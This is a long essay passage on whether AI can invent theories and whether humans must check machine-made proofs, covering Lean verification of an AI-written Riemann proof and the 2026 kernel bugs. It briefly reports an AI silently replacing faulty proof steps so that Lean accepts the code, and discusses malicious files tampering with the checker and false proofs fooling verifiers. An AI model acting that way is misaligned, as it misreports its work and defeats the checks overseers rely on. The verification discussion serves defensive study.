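Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss function, a measure of how badly it performs. The gradient shows which small adjustment would reduce the loss fastest. Klainerman asks what loss function would have led to calculus or genetics, and what gradient leads from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

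The history of gravity illustrates the difference between solving a set problem and originating an idea. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed adjusting the theory to remove the discrepancy, by changing the 2 in Newton's inverse-square law to 2.00000016. In 1915 Einstein removed it with a theory that no series of small corrections to Newton's law would have produced, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time rather than a force.

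However, training adjusts the model, not the theories it proposes. Once trained, a model can propose something unlike anything before it, just as no gradient led from Erdős's grid to the arrangement that beat it. An objective need not refer to theories to produce something that invents them. Evolution is the clearest example, since it produced people who invented calculus without selecting for that ability, though developers cannot learn from it which objective will work.

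One could also try to score theories directly. Suppose that a set of theorems has proofs with a total length of L. Adding a definition D, along with its basic lemmas, costs ℓ lines and shortens the total to L′. The value of D is then

L − L′ − ℓ.

If 40 theorems take 100 lines each to prove, the proofs total 4,000 lines. If a 300-line theory cuts each proof to 20 lines, the total falls to 1,100 lines, including the theory, which saves 2,900 lines. A machine can calculate this saving without relying on anyone's taste, and a system that finds proofs quickly could test thousands of definitions this way.

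Gangloff discusses a similar scheme, in which a system proposes a concept and scores it by how much follows from it. He thinks this solves only half the problem, because somebody still has to decide what sort of thing to propose. Another weakness of the formula is that its result depends on which theorems are chosen. Scoring Galois's groups on the algebra of 1830 would have missed most of their value, which lay in questions nobody had yet asked.

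### Theories that go beyond the data

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make a parallel argument about science. Their main example is human flight, for which the evidence around 1900 was discouraging. No flying animal weighed nearly as much as a person, many experimenters had failed, and eminent scientists dismissed the idea. The Wright brothers believed in it anyway, and that belief led them to the problems they had to solve (lift, propulsion and steering) and the new data they needed to collect. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model can't do this because it learns from what people have already written. They imagine a model trained on everything published up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. It would presumably have repeated the majority view that the Earth doesn't move.

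The unit distance result is a fair test of this claim, at least for mathematics. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so a system that only repeated the prevailing view would have tried to prove it, but OpenAI's model disproved it. A model may not need the Wrights' conviction, because conviction matters most to a person who has only one career. A system that can easily make hundreds of attempts can try both to prove a conjecture and to refute it, and see which works. This is much harder when each attempt requires building an aeroplane, as it did for the Wrights.

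In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people don't derive theories from data but guess at explanations and then criticise them. In Deutsch's account, a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter is easy to vary, because some other god's mood would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because a tilt that causes winter in the north must also cause summer in the south at the same time, and one can't drop that consequence without giving up the explanation.

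Deutsch doubts that systems built to predict will produce explanations, but he also holds that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain can. He thinks nobody has yet thought of the program that would do this, so he gives no principled reason for humans to stay ahead. His description of research as guessing and criticism resembles the loop in which a model proposes proofs and a proof assistant such as Lean rejects the invalid ones. The resemblance is partial because Lean cannot reject a poor explanation.

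Computer scientists have tried to automate the invention of theories since the 1970s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a program that rediscovered the form of known laws by looking for products and ratios of measurements that stay constant. For example, it recovered Kepler's third law, which says that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of its year. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it, and both 5.2³ and 11.86² are about 141. But people had chosen which two quantities to measure and given BACON little else.

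Two other early programs, Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO, were meant to generate their own concepts and conjectures. King writes that the problem they addressed remains unsolved. No one has shown how a machine can change the language it uses to represent a subject and invent concepts its designers did not supply.

### What was new in the unit distance construction

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, scaled so that one well-chosen distance equals one unit. On a grid with spacing 1, every point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². At distance √1105 it has 32, because 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17 and each of these primes doubles the count, starting from 4. Each further suitable prime doubles it again, but these primes get larger, so the distance and the grid must grow too. The grid grows so fast that the number of neighbours at the chosen distance increases more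 slowly than any fixed positive power of n, the number of points.

Number theorists treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole. In this system 5 is not prime because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and the doubling comes from the choice between these two factors. OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger and larger number systems, in which each number has d complex coordinates instead of one. A single small prime can then split into as many as d pairs of factors, so the same few primes supply more choices as d increases, and bigger primes are not needed.

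Each point then has about Aᵈ neighbours at distance one, and the arrangement needs about Cᵈ points, where A and C are fixed numbers with C > A > 1. Both quantities grow exponentially in d, so the number of neighbours is a fixed power of n, which refutes the conjecture. Keeping only one complex coordinate of each point places the arrangement in the plane. By construction, neighbours are one unit apart in every coordinate and no two points land in the same place.

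This works only if the number systems can keep growing without their points becoming too sparse, because sparser points would make C grow too. Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that suitable families of number systems exist. Number theorists therefore already knew all the main ingredients, but their connection to distances in a plane was a surprise.

Experts' comments on the result can support either answer. One of the mathematicians Alberto quotes said it showed that AI is capable of "original ingenious ideas". Another, Thomas Bloom, wrote that AI was helping people explore more fully the cathedral of mathematics that they had built over the centuries. His metaphor suggests that AI can help people find wonderful things within existing mathematics, which is different from designing its structure.

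### What was new in the Riemann proof

An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. The estimate keeps a weighted sum over the primes below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, for all x in ranges from some number Y to Y^(3/2). A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would add an oscillation that eventually pushed the sum past this bound, so no such zero exists. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2, so there are none with real part less than 1/2 either.

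The novelty is therefore mostly in the estimate. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of everything around it and says he does not derive the hard arithmetic bound there.

The bound comes from the chain of theta lifts, an idea that developed in stages. Alpöge recognised that an AI result OpenAI announced in October was Stepanov's method without repeated zeros. He and Claude found a way to imitate a zero repeated twice, then saw that each further lift gave more repetition, and Claude suggested using about √x lifts.

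Theta lifts are standard tools, and Liu takes a basic property of the underlying sums directly from André Weil's work. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetry. But Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that one of the two ideas he began with was "already new and shocking".

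Experts had a similar reaction to Claude's August result on the zeros. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". The keywords of Claude (2026) include two results that were in textbooks long before language models existed. They are the explicit formula, which links primes to zeros, and Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem about quadratic expressions.

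Mathematicians call these ideas new, though they consist of known parts. The same is true of nearly all new ideas in human mathematics. Galois's work is considered original, for example, even though Lagrange had studied rearrangements of an equation's solutions sixty years earlier.

Yates compares the Riemann proof to Move 37, which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. The comparison is apt, but it also supports the sceptics' case, because AlphaGo found a new move in a game whose rules people had already written.

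### Kinds of creativity

Gangloff argues that the question of whether AI is creative is too vague, because mathematicians have produced new ideas in several ways and a system might be good at some and bad at others. The table sets out his main cases.

| Source of the new idea | Historical example | Gangloff's view of current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a human practice into a mathematical object | Turing's 1936 machine, modelled on a clerk following rules | Out of reach, because nothing leads a system to pick the practice |
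| Borrowing a structure from science | Kolmogorov and Sinai's use of entropy, from physics, to classify abstract processes | Possible if models learn to simulate the physical world |
| Solving a problem by finding an example | A counterexample or a better construction | Already strong |
| Solving a problem by inventing a new kind of object | Galois's groups | Out of reach |
| Connecting two fields through quantities people can already calculate | A link between two descriptions of knots, which a trained model spotted in 2021 | Plausibly within reach |
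| Building the missing connection between two fields | The theorem explaining that link, which a mathematician constructed | Out of reach |

Mathematicians can make conjectures for different reasons. The Collatz conjecture generalises a pattern that people noticed in many calculations. By contrast, in the 1980s Gerhard Frey built an unusual curve from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and proposed that it would break a rule that mathematicians expected all curves of its type to obey. His claim was worth proving because Fermat's theorem would then follow from the rule.

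The unit distance construction, the Jacobian counterexample and the Navier–Stokes blow-up belong mostly to the third row of the table and partly to the fifth. Gangloff observes that nearly all of AI's headline discoveries in which the system itself chose what to search for consist of finding an example. He suggests that this is because models recombine moves they have learned, which is a good way to find an instance of a known kind of thing.

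Gangloff's explanation looks weaker now than when he published it in August. An AI system found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about every polynomial of a certain sort and so could not have been proved by a single example. Gangloff could fairly answer that this was deduction from known premises towards a stated goal, which he also expects machines to do well. None of the 2026 results clearly belongs in the fourth or sixth row.

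Gangloff's strongest claim, that recombining known moves cannot reach a new kind of object however long the search, goes too far. Lean has one fixed language for definitions, and the definition of a group takes only a few lines in it. A program that listed every possible definition would eventually write down groups, along with every other concept that can be stated formally. It would be useless in practice, because there are about 10³⁴⁰ strings of 200 characters from an alphabet of 50. The obstacle is therefore practical, though it may be hard to overcome. It lies in choosing well among far too many candidates, a skill that people have and a machine might learn.

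AI does write definitions in large numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the theorems in Alpöge's release depend on 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements), including some from Lean's existing library. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the release's 17 million lines as about 76,000. Much of the original was evidently scaffolding rather than concepts anyone would want to keep.

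Gangloff proposes a test for telling the two apart afterwards. A counterexample tends to be long and specific to its problem, while a new concept tends to be short and lead to further results. By this test, the best candidate for a new concept in 2026 is the chain of theta lifts. The idea can be stated in a sentence, and within nine days it had led to proofs for another family of zeta functions. But the credit is shared, since Alpöge supplied the setting, and nobody yet knows whether the chain will be useful outside the problem that produced it. That can take decades to become clear, as it did for Galois's groups.

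### Moving goalposts, or a ceiling

In reply, Jacob Tsimerman told Understanding AI that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. His point is strong against anyone who treats theory-building as obviously beyond machines, but it does not refute Klainerman, who was not moving the goalposts when he wrote that concepts matter more than theorems. Grothendieck was saying much the same in the 1980s, when machines posed no threat to mathematicians' jobs. He compared his way of working to soaking a nut until the shell opens by hand, instead of hitting it with a hammer.

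Yu Deng's version of the view is harder to test, because he expects people to redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI improves. If an AI produced a fruitful theory, one could always call that a detail of some larger project. Since no result could contradict the prediction, it is not much use for forecasting what machines will do.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues, more cautiously, that the evidence fits both a ceiling and continued growth. He told Understanding AI in the summer, before the Riemann proof, that mathematicians tend to comment on what AI can do now and not on where it is heading. The autumn's results strengthened the case for growth at solving stated problems, but they are weaker evidence about AI's ability to build theories, because hardly anyone has asked it to. Companies mostly set their models open problems, which have a clear test of success, and that choice partly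 explains why there is no great machine-made theory. The absence is still some evidence of a limit, because models that settled hundreds of problems in 2026 had many chances to introduce a concept that mathematicians would adopt, and the chain of theta lifts is the only prominent candidate.

### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested directly testing whether machines can originate ideas by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Einstein completed the theory in November 1915.

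The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then physicists had special relativity and the idea of combined space and time, and mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight, and in June 1911 he used this to predict that the Sun bends starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations that govern it. Those equations double the predicted bending and, without any adjustment, explain the extra 43 seconds of arc per century by which Mercury's orbit shifts.

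Mercury's orbit alone would not be enough to identify the right theory, since Hall's altered exponent also fits it. Deutsch's criterion favors general relativity because it has no number to adjust for Mercury, whereas Hall could have chosen a different exponent to fit a different orbit. A model that passed the test would need to choose a theory like general relativity over one like Hall's, even though the evidence available in 1911 barely distinguished them.

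Gangloff discusses a paper by Zahavy (2026) that examines the same discovery through argument instead of experiment. Zahavy holds that language models have mastered compressing data and have nearly mastered deduction, but cannot yet make the jump from experience to a new starting principle. Einstein made this jump by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy therefore thinks models will need realistic simulations they can act in, as well as text.

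Either result of Hassabis's test would be hard to interpret. A failure would prove little, because thousands of physicists had the same information in 1911 and nearly all of them failed too. The model would also be weaker overall, because there is far less text from before 1911 than developers use today. A success would be impressive only if the training data contained no later physics. Even then, sceptics could say that the model had combined existing geometry with existing physics, although the same could fairly be said of Einstein.

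The wording of the question would also matter. An examiner who asks for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity has already identified the right problem, a task that Klainerman expects people to keep. A harder test would give the model the physics of 1911 and ask which problems were worth working on.

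## Must humans check what machines produce?

If a machine has the idea for a theorem and writes the proof, somebody still has to find out whether the theorem is true. Some people think this keeps humans in the lead, because a result counts only once it is known to be right, and only people can know that. On this view, mathematicians would become judges, and no amount of machine output would add to knowledge until they had checked it.

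The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton defended a version of this view long before machines could find interesting proofs. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that a proof is the outcome of a social process, in which people come to believe a theorem after others have read the proof, criticised it, generalised it and used it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution. The process depends on limited human attention, and they expect it to fall behind machines that write papers in bulk.

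The events of 2026 provide a lot of evidence on whether people have to read a proof to know that it is correct. That is a separate question from whether a theorem that nobody has read is worth having, which is about the purpose of mathematics.

### Why checking is easier than finding

An answer can be much easier to check than to find. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, you could try dividing by each prime in turn, and the first that works is 83, the twenty-third prime. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. Proofs can also be easier to check than to find. If a proof has 20 steps and ten moves look reasonable at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences to search through, but a reader given the right one has only 20 steps to inspect.

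A judge can be much weaker than the person or machine being judged. Very few mathematicians could have found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but an undergraduate can confirm it. This is the best reason to think people could keep supervising machines that are better than them at mathematics.

Ordinary proofs are harder to check than this suggests, because they leave out steps that the reader has to fill in. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. It relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain it was right. Hales spent the next decade leading a project to produce a formal proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he puts the effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Similarly, the Fields medallist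 Peter Scholze wanted a formal proof of one of his own theorems to convince himself it was correct (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). In both cases mathematicians turned to machines because human checking had left doubts about a human proof.

### The four-colour theorem

The worry about proofs that nobody can read is also older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours confirming that it could contain none of them, a check that no person could repeat by hand.

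In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a proof at all. He argued that proofs are convincing, can be formalised, and can be surveyed, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole argument and see that it works. The four-colour proof convinced people, but they could not survey it. To accept it, they had to rely on evidence that a machine had worked properly, which is more like trusting an experiment than following an argument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who called the result a theorem had changed what they meant by "proof".

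Mathematicians accepted the theorem anyway, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof of it with the proof assistant Coq. The proof was no easier to survey, but people now had to trust one small checker that many people had used on many theorems, instead of programs written specially for this one.

Tymoczko was right that some trust in machines remains. But surveying a long proof also relies on something fallible, since a reader on page 600 has to trust their memory of page 10. If "proof" means an argument that a person can survey, people do have a permanent role, but only because of that definition. Even if no person could survey a machine's argument for a theorem, the theorem could still be true, and people could still have excellent reason to believe it.

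### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object that fits the description. In the earlier example, the claim is that two even numbers add up to an even number. A proof that m is even consists of a number a and a proof that m = 2a. A proof of the whole claim is a function that takes such a pair for m and another for n, with numbers a and b, and returns the number a + b with a proof that m + n = 2(a + b). If the function returned a × b by mistake, the proof that came with it would no longer fit the equation, and the kernel would reject it. Checking a proof is therefore the same routine job as checking that a program never uses a word where it needs a number.

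Only the kernel needs to be reliable. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything else, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". It makes no difference whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or how many failed attempts came before it.

Lean's rules also have to be sound. They belong to type theory, which Bertrand Russell began developing in 1903 to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Most mathematicians work in set theory, but Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that one can translate each theory into the other if set theory is given some extra axioms. If set theory with those axioms is consistent, so are Lean's rules.

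### Four questions about the Riemann proof

People still have to make sure that the kernel is checking the right thing. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask of any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. They became the basis of the four checks that the Riemann proof passed within a day of its release.

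**Does the Lean statement match the theorem?** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot this mistake in two lines of code, but one version of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions.

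The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because experts had already vetted Mathlib's two-line statement of it. The statement is that whenever ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes the negative even numbers because they are the zeros that mathematicians already understood. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere.

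**Does the code compile?** When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof compiled without errors on the day of the announcement.

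**Does the code prove the intended statement?** In millions of lines, a definition with a misleading name could easily go unnoticed, and the final theorem would then only look like the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that marks a gap in a proof, and code with gaps still compiles. The tool Comparator checks for both problems. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a trusted file containing the statement, the proof file, and a list of permitted axioms. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a trusted file that used only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool found that the statements in the two files matched, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

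Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so in principle a malicious file could tamper with the kernel that is checking it. The volunteers therefore exported the proof as about 62 gigabytes of plain data, which cannot run programs, and gave it to separate checkers. One of these, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, accepted the proof in under 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, took three and a quarter minutes. A person reading one line of the proof every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years.

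Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs of their own correctness. Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain version of set theory. It assumes that this set theory is consistent, since Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption necessary. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, to produce con-ron. A fault in the software that runs con-leche is very unlikely to occur in the software that runs con-ron as well.

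So machines had taken over much of the checking too. Claude wrote most of the proof and one of the checkers, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be troubling if only Claude's checker had accepted the proof, but nanoda and Lean's official kernel accepted it too. People contributed mainly by vetting the definitions, and they had done most of that beforehand. Hales counts over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, from more than 700 contributors. The contributors had carefully defined the zeta function years before anyone had a proof to test against it.

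### The kernel bugs of 2026

Four months before the Riemann proof, Lean's kernel accepted something false. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1, whatever positive whole number you start with. Kumar's code contained no gaps, and it passed both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda.

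*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. A definition in Lean can have a parameter that it never uses. When the kernel processed one complicated kind of definition, it dropped such parameters before checking them, so a meaningless term could go unchecked. Nanoda, a separate proof checker, did check these terms, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof was built in a way that passed both. Another researcher reduced the problem to a few lines on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. The bug in nanoda had been fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

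Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is decent evidence that a second checker helps, though Paulson could reply that people had gone looking for these faults, and that nobody had believed a false theorem because of them.

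Other problems lay outside the kernel. In September the security company Trail of Bits found that Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions gave different results when a program asked for a piece of text at an extremely distant position. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how to use this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem. The trick works only if the proof relies on an extra axiom that the compiler's results are correct, and Lean's list of a proof's axioms shows whether it does. The Riemann proof used a version of Lean with this fault, but its list of axioms shows that it didn't rely on the compiler in this way.

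AI is partly responsible for this run of discoveries. Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find another kernel bug, according to a release note from Lean (2026), and Trail of Bits was also using GPT-5.6. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, bets that within a year an AI-generated proof of something important will pass Comparator and still fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours.

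A false proof may well get past a proof checker, but if it survived for only a few days, that would be a modest failure by the standards of human refereeing. Alfred Kempe published a false proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for 11 years. Other referees learn very little from one referee's mistake, whereas a fix to a checker's kernel applies to every later proof, and people can recheck old proofs with it.

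### What a formal check leaves out

A proof assistant's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement captures what people meant. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with Terence Tao among its senior authors, separates these two checks and gives the second to human reviewers.

In OpenAI's October release, the Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes proves less than the paper claims. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew were not among the 45% that came with Lean code, which fits the idea that formal checking works. But of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved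 the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have thought it did.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that OpenAI's Lean proof of blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the proof in its paper. An AI can repair or replace a faulty step to get its code accepted by Lean without noting the change, so code that compiles doesn't show that the paper's argument is right. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that the solution is correct, though they find the written version mostly incomprehensible.

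Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether programs stop. Like the limits that Gödel and Turing found, this result gives people an advantage only if they can do what no program can. In practice, people resolve ambiguities by asking the writer what they meant, and a machine could ask too.

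Sometimes a proof is evidence that the formal statement is right. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If one of the groups on the list had the wrong definition, the list would probably be missing a real group, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This evidence is strong when people already know that the theorem is true, but much weaker for a new result, because a mistake in a definition can also make a hard problem easy.

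### The backlog

Verification could still limit how fast mathematics advances. About 400 of the October papers have no formal proof. If a careful referee needed 40 hours for each, checking them all would take one person about 16,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. Tao predicts a backlog of this kind, and has suggested that some of the prestige of finding a proof should pass to the people who "successfully verify and digest" it. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Max Weinreich doubts that this would attract many volunteers, since checking a flood of machine-written papers sounds boring to him. He expects companies to hand the refereeing to machines as well. He also points out that Tao's own explanation of the Jacobian counterexample was largely a report of what an AI had told him, as Tao disclosed.

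Machines are already reducing the backlog of proofs to be checked for correctness. The Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years to formalise, whereas Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now formalise an ordinary paper, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions. Some of the remaining difficulties are technical. De Moura writes that the present way of running outside checkers will not scale to libraries of a billion lines, which people in the Lean community are already proposing. His team is working on checking only what has changed, and nothing suggests the problem is insoluble.

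Machines can certify theorems faster than people can understand them, and nobody has shown how to change that. Avigad and colleagues describe an AI-written formal proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions that was harder to clean up than to replace, so the mathematicians discarded it and started again, still with help from AI. How much it matters that people can't keep up depends on how valuable a proof is when nobody has read it.

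### Whether the judge is the leading producer

Even if people had to check every result, that would not make them the leading producers of mathematics. In 1993 Nicholas Katz found a serious gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while refereeing it, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the gap the following year. Katz's work was essential, since without it the journal might have printed a broken proof, but mathematicians credit Wiles with the proof.

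The ease of checking also weakens the argument that people will stay ahead because they judge the work. It would let people supervise a stronger mathematician, but only because judging a proof takes much less ability than producing one. The kernel of a proof assistant, a program that only matches types, could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis if one were found, and this would not make it a better mathematician than the proof's author.

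Requiring human approval would still give people power over what enters the literature, which they might want to keep. It is also safer to rely on software that people wrote or supervised than on software that nobody understands, particularly if AI systems ever have a reason to deceive. These are arguments about what people should allow, but in practice mathematicians have stopped requiring that a person read a proof when a formal version exists. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof a day after its release, when even Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument. Claims about nature are different because no proof checker can verify them, so somebody has to do the experiment.

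One part of the judge's role does seem to belong to humans in principle. A person who asks a question has the last word on what they meant, however good machines become at guessing it. That authority doesn't extend to working out the answer, just as a client who commissions a bridge decides where it should go but leaves the design to the engineer. It also covers only questions that people ask. If machines start to pose most of the interesting questions themselves, there will be no human intention to compare the formal statement with.

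## Is mathematics the human understanding of it?

A program could certify that the Riemann hypothesis is true without anyone learning why. Some mathematicians and philosophers think that learning why is the point of mathematics. On their view, theorems are a means to human understanding, and a machine that certifies theorems nobody can follow has not done a mathematician's job. Even if they accept everything in the record of 2026 and grant that AI will eventually prove every conjecture that has a proof, they can still deny that it will replace people.

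### Thurston and the field that emptied

The classic defence of this view comes from William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) argues that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, however many definitions, theorems and proofs they produce. He compares counting theorems to what beginners do with computers when they print out the first 10,000 primes, then realise they wanted to understand the primes. He explains the quarrel over the four-colour theorem in the same way. People hardly doubted the result, but they wanted a proof they could understand.

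His main evidence is his own career. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, as a closed book divides into pages. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that gives the exact condition under which a manifold, the kind of curved space geometers study, can have a foliation. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising one another to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He says many interesting and approachable questions remained.

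Thurston blames his own habits. He wrote his papers in a formidable style that assumed a lot of background, and included cryptic remarks that mystified most readers, such as that a certain invariant measures "the helical wobble of a foliation". He also assumed that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and, in a profession that rewards theorems, needed some left to prove.

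He put far more work into explaining his next subject, three-dimensional manifolds. He gave many talks and mailed lecture notes every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, a 2019 history, describes the gradual growth of a school that shared his geometric vision.

So Thurston's work led mathematicians to leave one field and helped attract others to another, apparently because he communicated his ideas differently. But these are only two cases, and Thurston had a reason to tell the story this way. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work on three-dimensional manifolds as an example of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget his essay was a defence of that work.

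Mathematicians also disagree about whether Thurston described their aims correctly. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had described the understanding a teacher might want to give students, and had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published research. Hanna and Larvor (2020) criticise the habit of drawing general conclusions from quotations of famous mathematicians in *As Thurston Says*, and review evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are varied and unstable. Baker (2026) doubts in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that mathematicians have ever agreed on whether their aim is human understanding or new mathematics. The claim that mathematics is human understanding is therefore better read as an influential ideal than as a fact about what mathematicians want.

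### Whether the Riemann code is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede turn the ideal into an argument about the Riemann hypothesis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof lets people believe a theorem for reasons they can examine themselves, without taking anyone's word for it.
2. It can do this only if people can understand it and share its ideas.
3. Nobody can understand the 17 million lines of code that certify the Riemann hypothesis.
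4. The code is therefore not a proof in the sense that matters.

The first step is to separate what people work out for themselves from what they know by testimony. Someone who multiplies 17 by 23 knows from their own reasoning that the answer is 391, whereas most people know the distance to the Sun only because astronomers have measured it and told them. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematics is special because people can, in principle, know any result through their own reasoning. They add that for most of the history of mathematics, nobody could prove a new theorem without understanding the ideas that make it true.

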